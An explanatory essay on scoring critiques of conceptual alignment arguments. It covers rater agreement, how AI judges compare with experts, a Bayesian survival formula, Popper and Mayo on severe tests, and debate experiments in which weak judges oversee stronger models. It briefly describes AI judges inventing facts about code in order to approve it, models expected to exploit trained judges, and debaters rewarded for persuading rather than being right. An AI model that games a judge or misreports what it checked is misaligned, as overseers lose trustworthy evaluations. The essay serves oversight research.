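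Emery Cooper rated 946 of the first 951 critiques and 1,445 of the full 1,461. In the 2025 version, the next most active rater, Caspar Oesterheld, had rated 211. A single main rater probably applies the rubric more consistently than a changing group would. But if Cooper systematically underrates some kind of objection, nearly every rating of that kind will be too low, and a model can score better by copying the mistake.

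The other raters mainly serve as a check. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted average of the gaps, on a scale where 0 means identical ratings. The overall rating has half the weight, the product of strength and centrality has a fifth, and the other four ratings share the rest. If the main rater found a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall rating count. On the 209 critiques that both had rated, Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings, noticeably closer than those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, which were 0.208 away. Cooper and Oesterheld had worked on the same project and shared a research field, so outside raters might have agreed less.

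### Eight hours on 52 critiques

For a stricter test, Cooper and colleagues took a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23, all without seeing one another's ratings. The raters then discussed their differences and revised their scores over two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, plus some time in writing. They were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed.

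The table compares each set of ratings with the average of everyone's final ratings.

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Emery Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper, after rechecking but before discussion | 0.077 |
| Individual raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Some of the improvement is automatic, because each person's final ratings are part of the average. Still, the raters started out fairly close together and ended up closer. Discussion alone had not raised agreement in TASTE, but researchers there scored whole research proposals without as detailed a rubric. The two projects also measured agreement differently, so the contrast is only suggestive, though it fits the idea that a single objection is easier to judge than the overall merit of a piece of research.

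Cooper's rechecking is relevant to anyone who has to pay for judges, because a second look, before any discussion, closed most of the gap between her first ratings and the level that everyone reached after hours of meetings. She also had access to ratings from the best AI judges, but she thought they helped little compared with checking again. This is weak evidence, from one person and 52 critiques, but it suggests that some disagreement between judges comes from haste. Similarly, many of the large gaps in correctness ratings arose because raters had misjudged by eye what share of a critique's statements were true, and they usually fixed this quickly.

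The most direct support for judging arguments rather than conclusions came from a single critique. Raters held opposite views about whether its conclusion was right, but they ended up largely agreeing on how strong the critique was.

### The disagreements that remained

After discussion, the raters' scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were within 0.3 of each other for nearly all the critiques they had disagreed about, which is still a wide gap. For scores between about 0.2 and 0.8, Cooper and colleagues sometimes could not find any concrete reason for a difference that size. Differences near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 against 0.1, usually had a clear explanation.

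Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters read a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible. Disagreements over interpretation were also the hardest to resolve in the rest of the dataset. For example, a long post may have several conclusions, and how central a critique is depends on which conclusion the rater considers the main one. AI-written critiques caused extra trouble because a good point was occasionally followed by an example that showed a misunderstanding of it, and the raters disagreed about how much credit to give for the point.

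The second lasting disagreement was about an intuition. The position was that being poor doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic compared a person born without legs and a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper gave this objection a strength of 0.30, and the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83. There may be no fact that settles who is right. The Alignment Research Center's builder-breaker game partly avoids this problem by requiring an unambiguously wrong answer, but many alignment arguments depend on intuitions about what a future system would be like.

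The third was about whether a point was already "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position must already know it. The position was that every residential district should match the country's ethnic proportions, with compulsory relocation if quotas failed. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. An author who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, so the reply arguably adds nothing. But the position included no explanation of why equality should outweigh that right. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

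For the toy argument, "AI reviewers make mistakes" is priced in, because the argument starts from a 10% miss rate. "The reviewers may make the same mistakes" is harder to classify. An expert in AI might regard it as obvious, but the author multiplied the two rates as if it weren't true. Under the rubric, a point counts as priced in only if it's clear that the author would already know it, so this objection would get its full strength.

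A related problem is how much outside knowledge the judge should use. One position compares choosing a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it harms some particular person, and the deaf child would otherwise never have been born. Many people find that view attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The raters tried to balance the critique's initial appeal against what a well-read opponent would answer, and did not always agree on how to do so.

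Cooper and colleagues found that raters' differing views on the final conclusion caused much less disagreement than their differing interpretations. They concede that the result might have been different with other raters. Critiques about AI risk would have been a harder test if half the raters had been convinced that advanced AI is dangerous and half that it isn't.

### How well AI models judge

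Human judges are too slow to rule on hundreds of AI-generated objections, so the usual plan is to let a model do most of the judging. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, such a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an excellent judge would score only about 85, because the experts disagree with each other.

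LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other 40% is split equally between a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent and multiple-choice questions on decision theory, so the index measures more than judging. Cooper and colleagues report that, as of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (give or take 2.1), against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Models had almost reached the ceiling on the decision-theory questions, with Claude Fable 5 getting 98% right, so most of the remaining gap comes from LMCA and the consistency test. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. Newer models have probably closed part of the gap already.

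A judge's ratings can correlate highly with an expert's and still be inaccurate. Suppose a model's ratings always fall halfway between the expert's rating and 1, so it gives 0.5 to a worthless critique, 0.75 to one that deserves 0.5, and 1 to a perfect one. Its ratings correlate perfectly with the expert's, but anyone who used them to decide which arguments had survived would think that worthless objections had done serious damage.

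This problem was common among the models in the 2025 paper. By squared error, only a few came closer to the human overall ratings than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average of a little over 0.3. Squared error penalizes judges that give extreme ratings especially heavily, and many of these models could still tell good critiques from bad ones. When GPT-5 compared critiques of the same position, its ranking error was 0.080, less than half the 0.173 expected from random ratings. The error for a wrongly ordered pair is the gap between the human ratings, so confusing an excellent critique with a terrible one adds the most error. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to judging critiques.

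### Teaching a model to reject bad objections

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a judge by training it on these expert ratings. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, a much weaker judge than the leading models. They asked it for a single digit from 0 to 9 without written reasoning, and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Training moved those probabilities toward the expert's rating, with some allowance for nearby digits because the expert ratings are uncertain.

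The training was repeated with five different divisions of the data, and each time the model was tested on critiques it hadn't seen. Its ranking error fell in all five, closing about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the gain came from recognizing bad critiques. On one of the five test sets, the critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower were examined.

| Worthless critiques by | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
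|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model gave very high scores to about 17 of the 58 worthless AI-written critiques and about 4 of the 42 human-written ones. One explanation is that it mistook fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. The researchers point to another, which is how the AI-written critiques were selected. The dataset's creators chose them partly by using AI judges, looking for critiques on which the best judges disagreed and including some that judges had wrongly rated highly. The AI-written critiques in the test were therefore somewhat more likely than usual to fool an AI judge. The researchers consider this effect fairly weak, since nobody had selected critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

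Style seems to have been only part of the problem. The untrained model gave worthless human critiques an average score of 0.62, so it was far too lenient with critics in general.

The researchers tested the trained model on reworded critiques to see whether it had merely learned to recognize a style, and it kept its advantage. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, with the trained model doing worse than the original on two of the five divisions. Longer training on one division cut the ranking error there from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin. Rewording can't rule out every superficial cue, and the ratings the model learned to reproduce come mostly from one person. The researchers also expect that a model trained to score well with this judge would find ways to exploit it, as has happened with other judges.

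Comparing judges across projects is difficult. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used up to 747 of the human-written critiques to check how training had changed several models as raters. The instructions for Cooper and colleagues' seven-part ratings were not public, so the 2026 paper used its own. Its results can show whether a model became a better or worse rater, but not how it compares with the models in the original paper.

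### From ratings to a survival score

LMCA rates critiques, but Cooper and colleagues don't propose a score for the position under attack. One is fairly easy to construct from their rubric, because the product of strength and centrality is the share of confidence a reader should lose. For example, a judge might give these invented ratings to three objections to the toy argument.

| Objection | Centrality | Strength | Product |
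|---|---|---|---|
| The 1% ignores how many plans start out flawed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The reviewers may miss the same errors | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Each reviewer misses 12% of errors, not 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The first objection is not quite a complete refutation, because the 1% limit holds when flawed plans are rare. The second gives a good reason to expect shared errors, but no evidence of how many there are. The third is well supported but hardly matters.

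Under the worst-objection rule, the score is whatever the most damaging objection leaves standing:

score = 1 − largest product = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

The multiplying rule lets each objection remove its share of what the others have left:

score = (1 − 0.81) × (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.10

The worst-objection rule counts only the strongest objection, so an argument that faces five separate objections worth 0.4 each scores 0.6, the same as an argument that faces only one. The multiplying rule gives the first argument 0.08, which seems closer to the confidence a reader should have left, if the objections really are separate.

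Objections often overlap. If five critics all say that the reviewers may miss the same errors, a reader learns no more than from the first, but the multiplying rule counts the objection five times and lowers the toy argument's score from 0.10 to 0.01. Trivial objections also add up. Twenty quibbles worth 0.09 each would reduce an otherwise good argument to 0.15, below the 0.19 that the worst-objection rule gives to an argument with a nearly fatal flaw. Since AI critics can produce objections in bulk, somebody would have to group the duplicates first and count only the best version of each. Objections that partly overlap are harder to group than exact repeats.

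Both rules can also be too generous. In the earlier example, either X or Y was enough to make Z true. If one critic refutes X and another refutes Y, and each objection is worth 1/3, the worst-objection rule gives a score of 0.67 and the multiplying rule 0.44, although nothing is left of the case for Z. Raters following the rubric avoid this error when a single critique attacks both X and Y, because they have to consider the attacked claims together. A judge could therefore merge all the successful objections into one critique and rate that. Duplicates would then add nothing, and objections that defeat the argument only in combination would get full weight. The drawback is that the whole score would depend on one rating of a long, complicated text.

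Deciding whether an argument has survived also requires a cutoff. If a product of 0.5 or more counts as a refutation, the toy argument clearly fails. But the position on poverty and freedom would survive with Cooper as judge and fail with any of the other three judges. A cutoff in the middle of the scale falls where raters had the most trouble agreeing, so publishing the score along with the verdict would be wise.

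### Lenient and credulous judges

A judge who is too lenient toward critics lowers the score under either rule, but the error is worse under the multiplying rule. For example, a judge whose ratings always fall halfway between the correct value and 1 might rate the objections to two arguments. The first argument faces one objection that deserves 0.5, and the second faces three worthless objections.

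| Argument | Correct ratings | Lenient judge, worst objection | Lenient judge, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection that deserves 0.5 | 0.50 under both rules | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three worthless objections | 1.00 under both rules | 0.50 | 0.13 |

With the worst-objection rule, both scores are too low, but the second argument still scores higher. With the multiplying rule, the second argument scores lower, even though it is better, because more people attacked it. Any judge who is equally lenient toward every objection has the same effect. The model that accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as people did in the definitions experiment would have caused this kind of problem.

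A credulous judge's errors are less uniform. They depend on who wrote the objection and how, because the judge accepts an objection when the critic sounds sure of it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking whether a judge verifies a critique or just accepts it as testimony. One way to check is to include critiques that sound right but are wrong, like the first one about Aunt Dahlia.

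The worst-objection rule offers little protection here, because one bad ruling can make a sound argument fail. Suppose the untrained Qwen model judges three worthless objections to a sound argument. Assume also that its overall ratings stand in for the product and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one objection scores 0.9 or more is then 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%, if AI models wrote the objections, and 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, if people did. Two equally sound arguments could therefore get very different scores only because one had AI critics and the other had human ones.

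## What survival says about correctness

An argument that survives critique may be sound, or the critics may have missed its flaws. To judge which is more likely, a reader needs to know how often critics miss flaws and how common flawed arguments were to begin with. Doctors need the same kind of information to interpret a negative screening test: how often the test misses the disease and how common the disease is. It also helps to know how often critics reject sound arguments.

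### The survival formula

Here, an argument is sound if its premises are true and adequately support its conclusion, and flawed otherwise. Suppose half of a pool of 1,000 arguments are sound. One critic attacks every argument and refutes 30% of the flawed ones (the detection rate). It also refutes 2% of the sound ones (the false refutation rate) through mistakes that the judge doesn't catch. That leaves 350 flawed arguments and 490 sound ones, so a surviving argument has a 490 in 840, or 58%, chance of being sound, up from 50% before the attack.

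The calculation works for any pool if we use odds, meaning the number of sound arguments for each flawed one:

odds after survival = odds before × (1 − false refutation rate) / (1 − detection rate)

The numerator is the share of sound arguments that survive, here 98%, and the denominator is the share of flawed arguments that survive, here 70%. Dividing them gives 1.4, so survival raises the odds that an argument is sound from 1 to 1.4. This is Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, applied to a test with two possible results. The toy argument about the two reviewers went wrong by leaving out this step. The same formula, applied to plans and reviewers instead of arguments and critics, gives the 8% for the batch in which 900 of 1,000 plans were flawed.

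The fraction captures all the evidence that the critique provides. If critics refute 90% of flawed arguments but also 90% of sound ones, the fraction is 1, and the survivors are no more likely to be sound than the arguments that went in. Harsh critics can therefore be as uninformative as critics who never refute anything. The fraction could even fall below 1, making survival slight evidence against an argument, for instance if careful authors give critics more to attack by stating their assumptions openly.

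The detection rate matters far more than the false refutation rate for interpreting survival. Eliminating false refutations would raise the fraction only from 1.4 to 1.43, but raising detection to 90% would increase it to 9.8. The false refutation rate matters much more when a critic refutes an argument. At the original rates, a refutation multiplies the odds that the argument is flawed by 0.30/0.02, or 15. An argument would have to survive about eight such critics to offset one refutation.

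### Five critics, twenty critics

If several critics attack the same argument, and a single refutation is enough to sink it, the fraction applies once for each critic:

odds after surviving *n* critics = odds before × [(1 − false refutation rate) / (1 − detection rate)]ⁿ

For five critics, 1.4⁵ is about 5.4, which turns a 50% chance of soundness into 84%.

The chance that a surviving argument is sound still depends on how many arguments were sound to begin with. In the earlier example, a team used AI to write fifty arguments in a quarter. If only six were sound, an argument that survives all five critics has a 42% chance of being sound. If thirty were sound, the chance is 89% with the same critics.

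The formula also assumes that critics make mistakes independently, both when they miss flaws and when they wrongly refute sound arguments. Agreement can easily look more independent than it is. In an experiment from *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), AI agents drawing on one shared feed accepted a rumor more than half the time, both under majority voting and under review by a judge with access to the original material.

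The extreme case is a shared blind spot, a flaw that every critic on the panel misses for the same reason. Suppose one in five flawed arguments has such a flaw, and each critic still catches 30% of the other flawed arguments. The table shows what happens to the pool of 500 sound and 500 flawed arguments.

| Critics | Sound survivors | Flawed survivors, no blind spots | Chance a survivor is sound | Flawed survivors, with blind spots | Chance a survivor is sound |
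|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 350 | 58% | 380 | 56% |
| 5 | 452 | 84 | 84% | 167 | 73% |
| 20 | 334 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% | 100 | 77% |
| 80 | 99 | 0 | Almost 100% | 100 | 50% |

An argument that survives twenty mediocre critics is almost certainly sound if the critics have no blind spots. When they do have blind spots, going from five critics to twenty raises the chance that a surviving argument is sound by only four percentage points. That chance peaks at 79% with about a dozen critics, who reject most of the arguments whose flaws critics can detect. Later critics reject almost nothing but sound arguments, and by the eightieth critic, a surviving argument is slightly more likely to be flawed than sound.

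Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same reversal in archaeological and legal evidence, where unanimous support can eventually reduce confidence. They calculate that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. They also examined the tests that cryptographers use to check whether a large number is prime. Some earlier analyses had underestimated, by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰ (roughly a trillion trillion), how often these tests fail to catch an error.

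The decline after a dozen critics depends on false refutations being independent too. If every critic wrongly refutes the same 2% of sound arguments, the other 490 survive any number of attacks, and the chance levels off at 83%. The actual pattern is probably somewhere in between, because some sound arguments are easier to misread than others.

Extra critics also make refutations less reliable. If critics have blind spots and make mistakes independently, five of them refute 381 arguments, of which 48 (13%) are sound. Twenty refute 566, of which 166 (29%) are sound. Rejecting a third of the sound arguments may be acceptable to someone who wants to avoid dangerous mistakes, but it is a serious error for someone measuring how much good research a team produced.

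### Popper's objection to the 84%

The philosopher Karl Popper would have accepted the record of survival but rejected the probability of correctness drawn from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, in his view, seeing 1,000 white swans gives no additional reason to believe that all swans are white, though one black swan can refute the claim. Popper called a theory "corroborated" when it passed severe tests, by making predictions that had seemed highly improbable beforehand. He did not count corroboration as evidence that the theory is true, or even that it is better than an untested rival that nobody has refuted.

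Several of Popper's requirements for scientific theories carry over to conceptual alignment arguments, even though most of these arguments are never tested against observations. He wanted people to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation. He preferred theories that rule out more, which counts against the toy argument's emptiest revision, that an approved plan "may still hide a dangerous error". He also accepted a repair only if it led to new testable predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and discovered Neptune in 1846. The toy argument's reply that a bad batch "doesn't contain real plans" leads to no new testable prediction.

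One black swan refutes the rule that all swans are white only if people accept that they saw one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes Popper comparing this acceptance to a jury's verdict, which "need not be true merely because the jury has accepted it" and which a court can later overturn. In adversarial critique, a judge's ruling that an objection succeeds is equally provisional. The false refutation rate measures how often such rulings reject sound arguments.

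Popper's position is weak when someone has to act. A developer who relies on an argument that a monitoring scheme will catch a deceptive model is making a prediction. In 1965 the philosopher Wesley Salmon argued against Popper that either science includes some inductive reasoning or it has no predictive content. Popper advised people to base predictions on the best-tested theory, but insisted that tests had no bearing on the future. *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020) quotes his defense, which was that he knew of nothing more rational than "a well-conducted critical discussion". That is a reason to hold critique rounds, but it gives the developer no way to judge how much to rely on the result.

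Some of Popper's sympathizers also see this gap. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, argues that Popper's advice about acting on tested theories contradicts his rejection of induction, and that a consistent follower should give a purely negative answer to both problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes another objection to Peter Urbach, which is that Popper appears committed to the view that every universal theory has zero probability. If the prior odds are zero, the survival formula returns zero however many critics fail, so a theory that passed every test would be no more probable than one already refuted.

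### Mayo's question about the test

The philosopher Deborah Mayo takes the idea of a severe test from Popper, who she says never adequately defined it, and draws a more positive conclusion. *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018) starts from the minimal rule that if a method had little or no chance of finding flaws in a claim, its failure to find any is no evidence for the claim.

In the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, a Texan fires at the side of a barn and then paints bull's-eyes around the clusters of holes. The holes fit the targets, but this doesn't test his aim. An author who rewrites a claim after each round of critique does something similar if the final wording gets credit for surviving the earlier attacks.

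Mayo also describes how the philosopher C. S. Peirce examined a formula by a Dr. Playfair that linked elements' specific gravities to their atomic weights. Playfair had found many matches, but had adjusted the formula afterwards in half the cases. Peirce paired the specific gravities of some elements with the atomic weights of others, so that any match could only be luck, and found about as many matches. In terms of the survival formula, Playfair's fraction was about 1. Mayo points out that Playfair's formula might still have been true, but that he had tested it badly.

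Her stronger rule is that a claim has evidence to the extent that it survives a test highly capable of exposing its flaws. For example, she weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip. All three show a gain of at least four pounds, and all correctly register the extra weight when she holds three one-pound books. She argues that it would be an absurd coincidence if the scales were accurate for the books and all wrong about her, so the conclusion is more reliable than any single scale.

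A panel of critics can earn trust, but it needs to be tested on arguments already known to be sound or flawed. Without that test, five critics who agree might all be making the same mistake.

In a pass-or-fail critique, severity is the chance that the panel would have refuted the argument if it were flawed. For five critics without blind spots, that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the judge gives graded scores, severity depends on the score the argument received. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, which discusses an earlier book by Mayo, describes severity as the probability that, if the hypothesis were false, the fit would have been worse than the one observed. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5, and 70% of flawed arguments score below it, 75% below 0.55 and 98% below 0.95. An argument that scores 0.55 passes with a severity of 75%, and one that scores 0.95 passes with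 a severity of 98%, although the detection rate at the pass mark is 70% for both.

### Where the three readings part

The severity figure of 83% and the Bayesian figure of 84% are close only because half the arguments in that pool were sound. In the pool with six sound arguments out of fifty, the Bayesian figure falls to 42%, while severity stays at 83% because the critics haven't changed. Mayo would say that survivors from both pools have passed the same test. A Bayesian would add that a survivor from the second pool is more likely than not to be flawed, which I think is what a developer most needs to know.

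In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon also recommends evaluating theories with Bayes's theorem, in place of the traditional schema in which a theory gains support whenever one of its predictions comes true. To use the theorem, somebody has to supply starting odds. In medical screening, those come from counting patients, but nobody has a count of sound and flawed alignment arguments. Two honest readers can therefore start with very different odds and still disagree after the same five critics have examined an argument.

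Mayo makes a different objection, that a low error rate over many cases doesn't by itself show that anyone did a good job in the case at hand. Critics who catch 30% of flawed arguments overall may have no chance of catching one that ignores starting rates, because none of them thinks to check for that. If the toy argument survived such critics, that would be fair evidence that its arithmetic is right, and perhaps that the misses are independent, but no evidence about the starting rate. A useful record would therefore list which errors the critics looked for.

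The severity of a test, meaning how likely it was to expose a falsehood, is hard to estimate for open-ended claims without knowing which alternatives to consider. Newton's theory of gravity passed two centuries of tests that it would also have passed if Einstein's theory were correct, since the two agree closely in most circumstances. The Bayesian detection rate has the same problem, because it averages over kinds of flaw that nobody has fully listed.

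Popper, Mayo and Bayesians agree that an argument gains no support from surviving critics who could not have found the flaw. Popper would not count the critique as a genuine attempt at refutation, Mayo would not call it a test, and in the Bayesian formula the fraction is 1, so the probability that the argument is correct does not change. They disagree about what surviving a demanding critique adds. For Popper it adds a good record, for Mayo evidence that particular errors are absent, and for a Bayesian a higher probability that the argument is correct.

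A scorer can publish the fraction separately from the starting odds, for example by reporting that surviving these critics multiplies the odds of soundness by about 5.4. Readers can then apply that multiplier to whatever starting odds they find plausible. Calculating the multiplier still requires an estimate of the detection rate, including an allowance for blind spots. With the blind spots in the table, the multiplier for five critics is only 2.7.

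### A bad argument for a true conclusion

When an argument survives critique, the record directly shows only that no stated objection has gone unanswered, and even that depends on the judge having recognized a good answer. It does not directly show that the argument's reasoning is valid (the conclusion follows from the premises) or that its conclusion is true, though people may take survival to mean either.

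Valid reasoning can start from a false premise. The argument about Aunt Dahlia is valid, but if some of her beliefs are false, Bertie may have no duty to marry anyone. An author can also answer every stated objection and still be wrong, as the toy argument's author was after adding the proviso about independence.

The toy argument can reach a true conclusion. Suppose its author applies it to a batch in which 100 of 1,000 plans are flawed, the two reviewers miss errors independently, and they never reject a sound plan. One flawed plan gets through along with 900 sound ones, so an approved plan has about a 0.1% chance of containing a dangerous error. The author's claim of "at most 1%" is correct. But the author didn't consider how many plans were flawed, and would have claimed 1% just as confidently for the batch where the true chance was 8%.

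A critic who points this out should win, even though the conclusion happens to be true. If the judge rejects the objection because the figure is right for this batch, the argument will be recorded as sound, and a developer may use it on the next batch, where the figure could be wrong.

The rubric from Cooper and colleagues treats arguments differently from bare claims in such cases. Refuting an argument removes only the confidence the argument added. Suppose a developer was 80% sure that a plan was safe, and an argument raised this to 96%. A complete refutation returns the developer to 80%, not to zero. An objection whose strength times centrality is 0.25 removes a quarter of the 16-point gain, leaving the developer 92% sure.

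This also limits what we can infer about a conclusion from a survival score. In the earlier pool, half the arguments are sound and there are no blind spots. If we also assume that sound arguments always have true conclusions, that half of the flawed ones do too, and that critics are equally good at catching flaws whether or not the conclusion is true, then an argument that survives five critics has a true conclusion 92% of the time. An argument that they refute still has a true conclusion 55% of the time, so treating the conclusions of refuted arguments as false would be wrong more often than right.

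The assumption that critics are equally good in either case may be optimistic, because people tend to look less hard for mistakes in an argument whose conclusion they already believe. If critics and judges let such arguments through, authors can raise their scores by defending popular conclusions, and survival becomes another measure of what experts already prefer.

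## Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers have tested critique on questions with known answers to find out how often critics and judges let a bad answer through. In programming problems, for example, a hidden set of tests shows whether a program works. The judge rules without seeing the tests, and the researchers then count how many right and wrong answers it accepted. These counts give measured values for the two rates in the survival formula.

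### Stories the judge could not read

Early results depended on what the judge could see. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a test in which two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue about a question on it. The judge hasn't read the story, but can see verified quotations that the debaters choose. Debate is compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Debate did better than consultancy in a 2023 experiment of this kind by Michael and colleagues, and again in 2024 when Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters also helped, again with text that the judge could not read.

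Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the benefit seems to have come from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. According to *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, debate did slightly better than consultancy on these questions, but only one of four judges did better with debate than alone. Someone judging a conceptual alignment argument can usually read the whole argument, so these weaker results are the better guide.

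### What a critic added on code and puzzles

In an experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a strong AI model, the proposer, solves a competitive programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, where a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the answer and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model from the same developer, given everything except the answer key, judges whether the answer is right. For comparison, the same judge also evaluates the proposer's defense of its answer without a critic.

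The tests covered five pairings of debater and judge, on 976 programming problems or 120 puzzles. The critic helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three where it helped, wrong answers that the judge endorsed fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points as a share of all answers. Only about a quarter to two-fifths of all answers were wrong, so the drop as a share of wrong answers was much larger.

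The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the published error counts. The multiplier is the fraction from the survival formula, which here is the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

| Debater and judge | Right accepted, no critic | Wrong accepted, no critic | Multiplier | Right accepted, with critic | Wrong accepted, with critic | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
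| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 99% | 49% | 2.0 | 100% | 22% | 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 96% | 70% | 1.4 | 99% | 47% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 95% | 61% | 1.6 | 95% | 33% | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 93% | 42% | 2.2 | 95% | 42% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 84% | 38% | 2.2 | 88% | 43% | 2.1 |

The figures without a critic are approximate because they assume the same mix of right and wrong answers as in the debates. The Gemini judge was given some different answers, and the smallest judge was given extra problems.

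For the larger Qwen pairing, debate had a detection rate of 67% and a false refutation rate of 5%. If half the answers in a pool were right, an answer this judge accepted would have a 61% chance of being right without a critic and a 74% chance with one. The Gemini judge did best, but its multiplier of 4.5 is based on only 45 wrong answers, 10 of which it accepted.

With a critic, the gpt-oss judge's verdicts were slightly more useful than the Opus judge's, but the gpt-oss critic contributed almost nothing to this result. The gpt-oss judge rejected more than half of the wrong answers without it. Measuring what critics contribute to a survival score therefore requires running the judge without them as well.

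The critics were allowed to agree with an answer. When the Opus judge saw only the proposer's answer, it rejected about a third of the right answers, but after reading the critic's first statement it accepted nearly all of the right ones. A critic allowed only to attack could not have had this effect.

### The critic must know more, and the judge must check

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They compared the critic's own agreements and disagreements with the judge's verdicts on the answers alone, using a score that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings where debate helped. In the other two, it was slightly worse or ahead by less than a percentage point. All five debaters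 were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

Across the five pairings, critics caught between 47% and 78% of the wrong answers and objected to between 1% and 16% of the right ones. The Opus critic caught only 49% of the wrong answers, about the same as the gpt-oss critic. It still helped because its judge, when shown only the answer, rejected many right answers.

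The judge also has to check objections. In one programming problem, the program had to build a tree of *n* points whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, or report that no such tree existed. The program being judged treated any total of *n* or more as possible, but the real minimum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge worked through the sample cases and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the real minimum, the judge made up a new test, found that the program built a tree with the wrong total, and rejected it.

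The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection differently. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic identified this input but misstated the program's output. In a table, the judge said the program had a special rule for zero, which the code did not contain, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself before reaching a correct verdict. In the successful pairings, judges with a critic checked 91% to 100% of the time. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It seems to have treated having a critic as a substitute for checking. No human has yet tested how reliable these labels are, though labeling errors would have to be large to produce such a drop.

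The five pairings can't show which condition matters more, because both conditions failed in the same two pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the split more simply, as a minimum level of capability that the judge must reach. But a very capable judge benefits less from a critic. When the researchers gave the larger Qwen model's transcripts to a judge as large as the critic, the benefit of debate fell from 14 points to about 3.

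### The first objection did most of the work

In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the Opus pairing, stopping after the opening statement cut the estimated cost from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle. In the two pairings where the team tried replacing the critic with a second independent advocate for the proposer's side, the advocate did not work as well as the critic.

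Further debate could do harm. With the smallest judge, adding the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and only 28 acceptances into rejections. The judge accepted 88% of right answers, up from 83%, but also 43% of wrong ones, up from 32%. Its overall error rate hardly changed, but the multiplier fell from about 2.6 to 2.1. If arguments are scored by whether they survive critique, an author who persuades a weak judge to change its verdict makes every surviving argument a little less trustworthy.

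### Critics trained to win

None of these critics had been trained to win debates. Authors and critics who face the same judge for long enough will learn what persuades it, and AI systems can learn this very quickly if developers reward them for persuading the judge.

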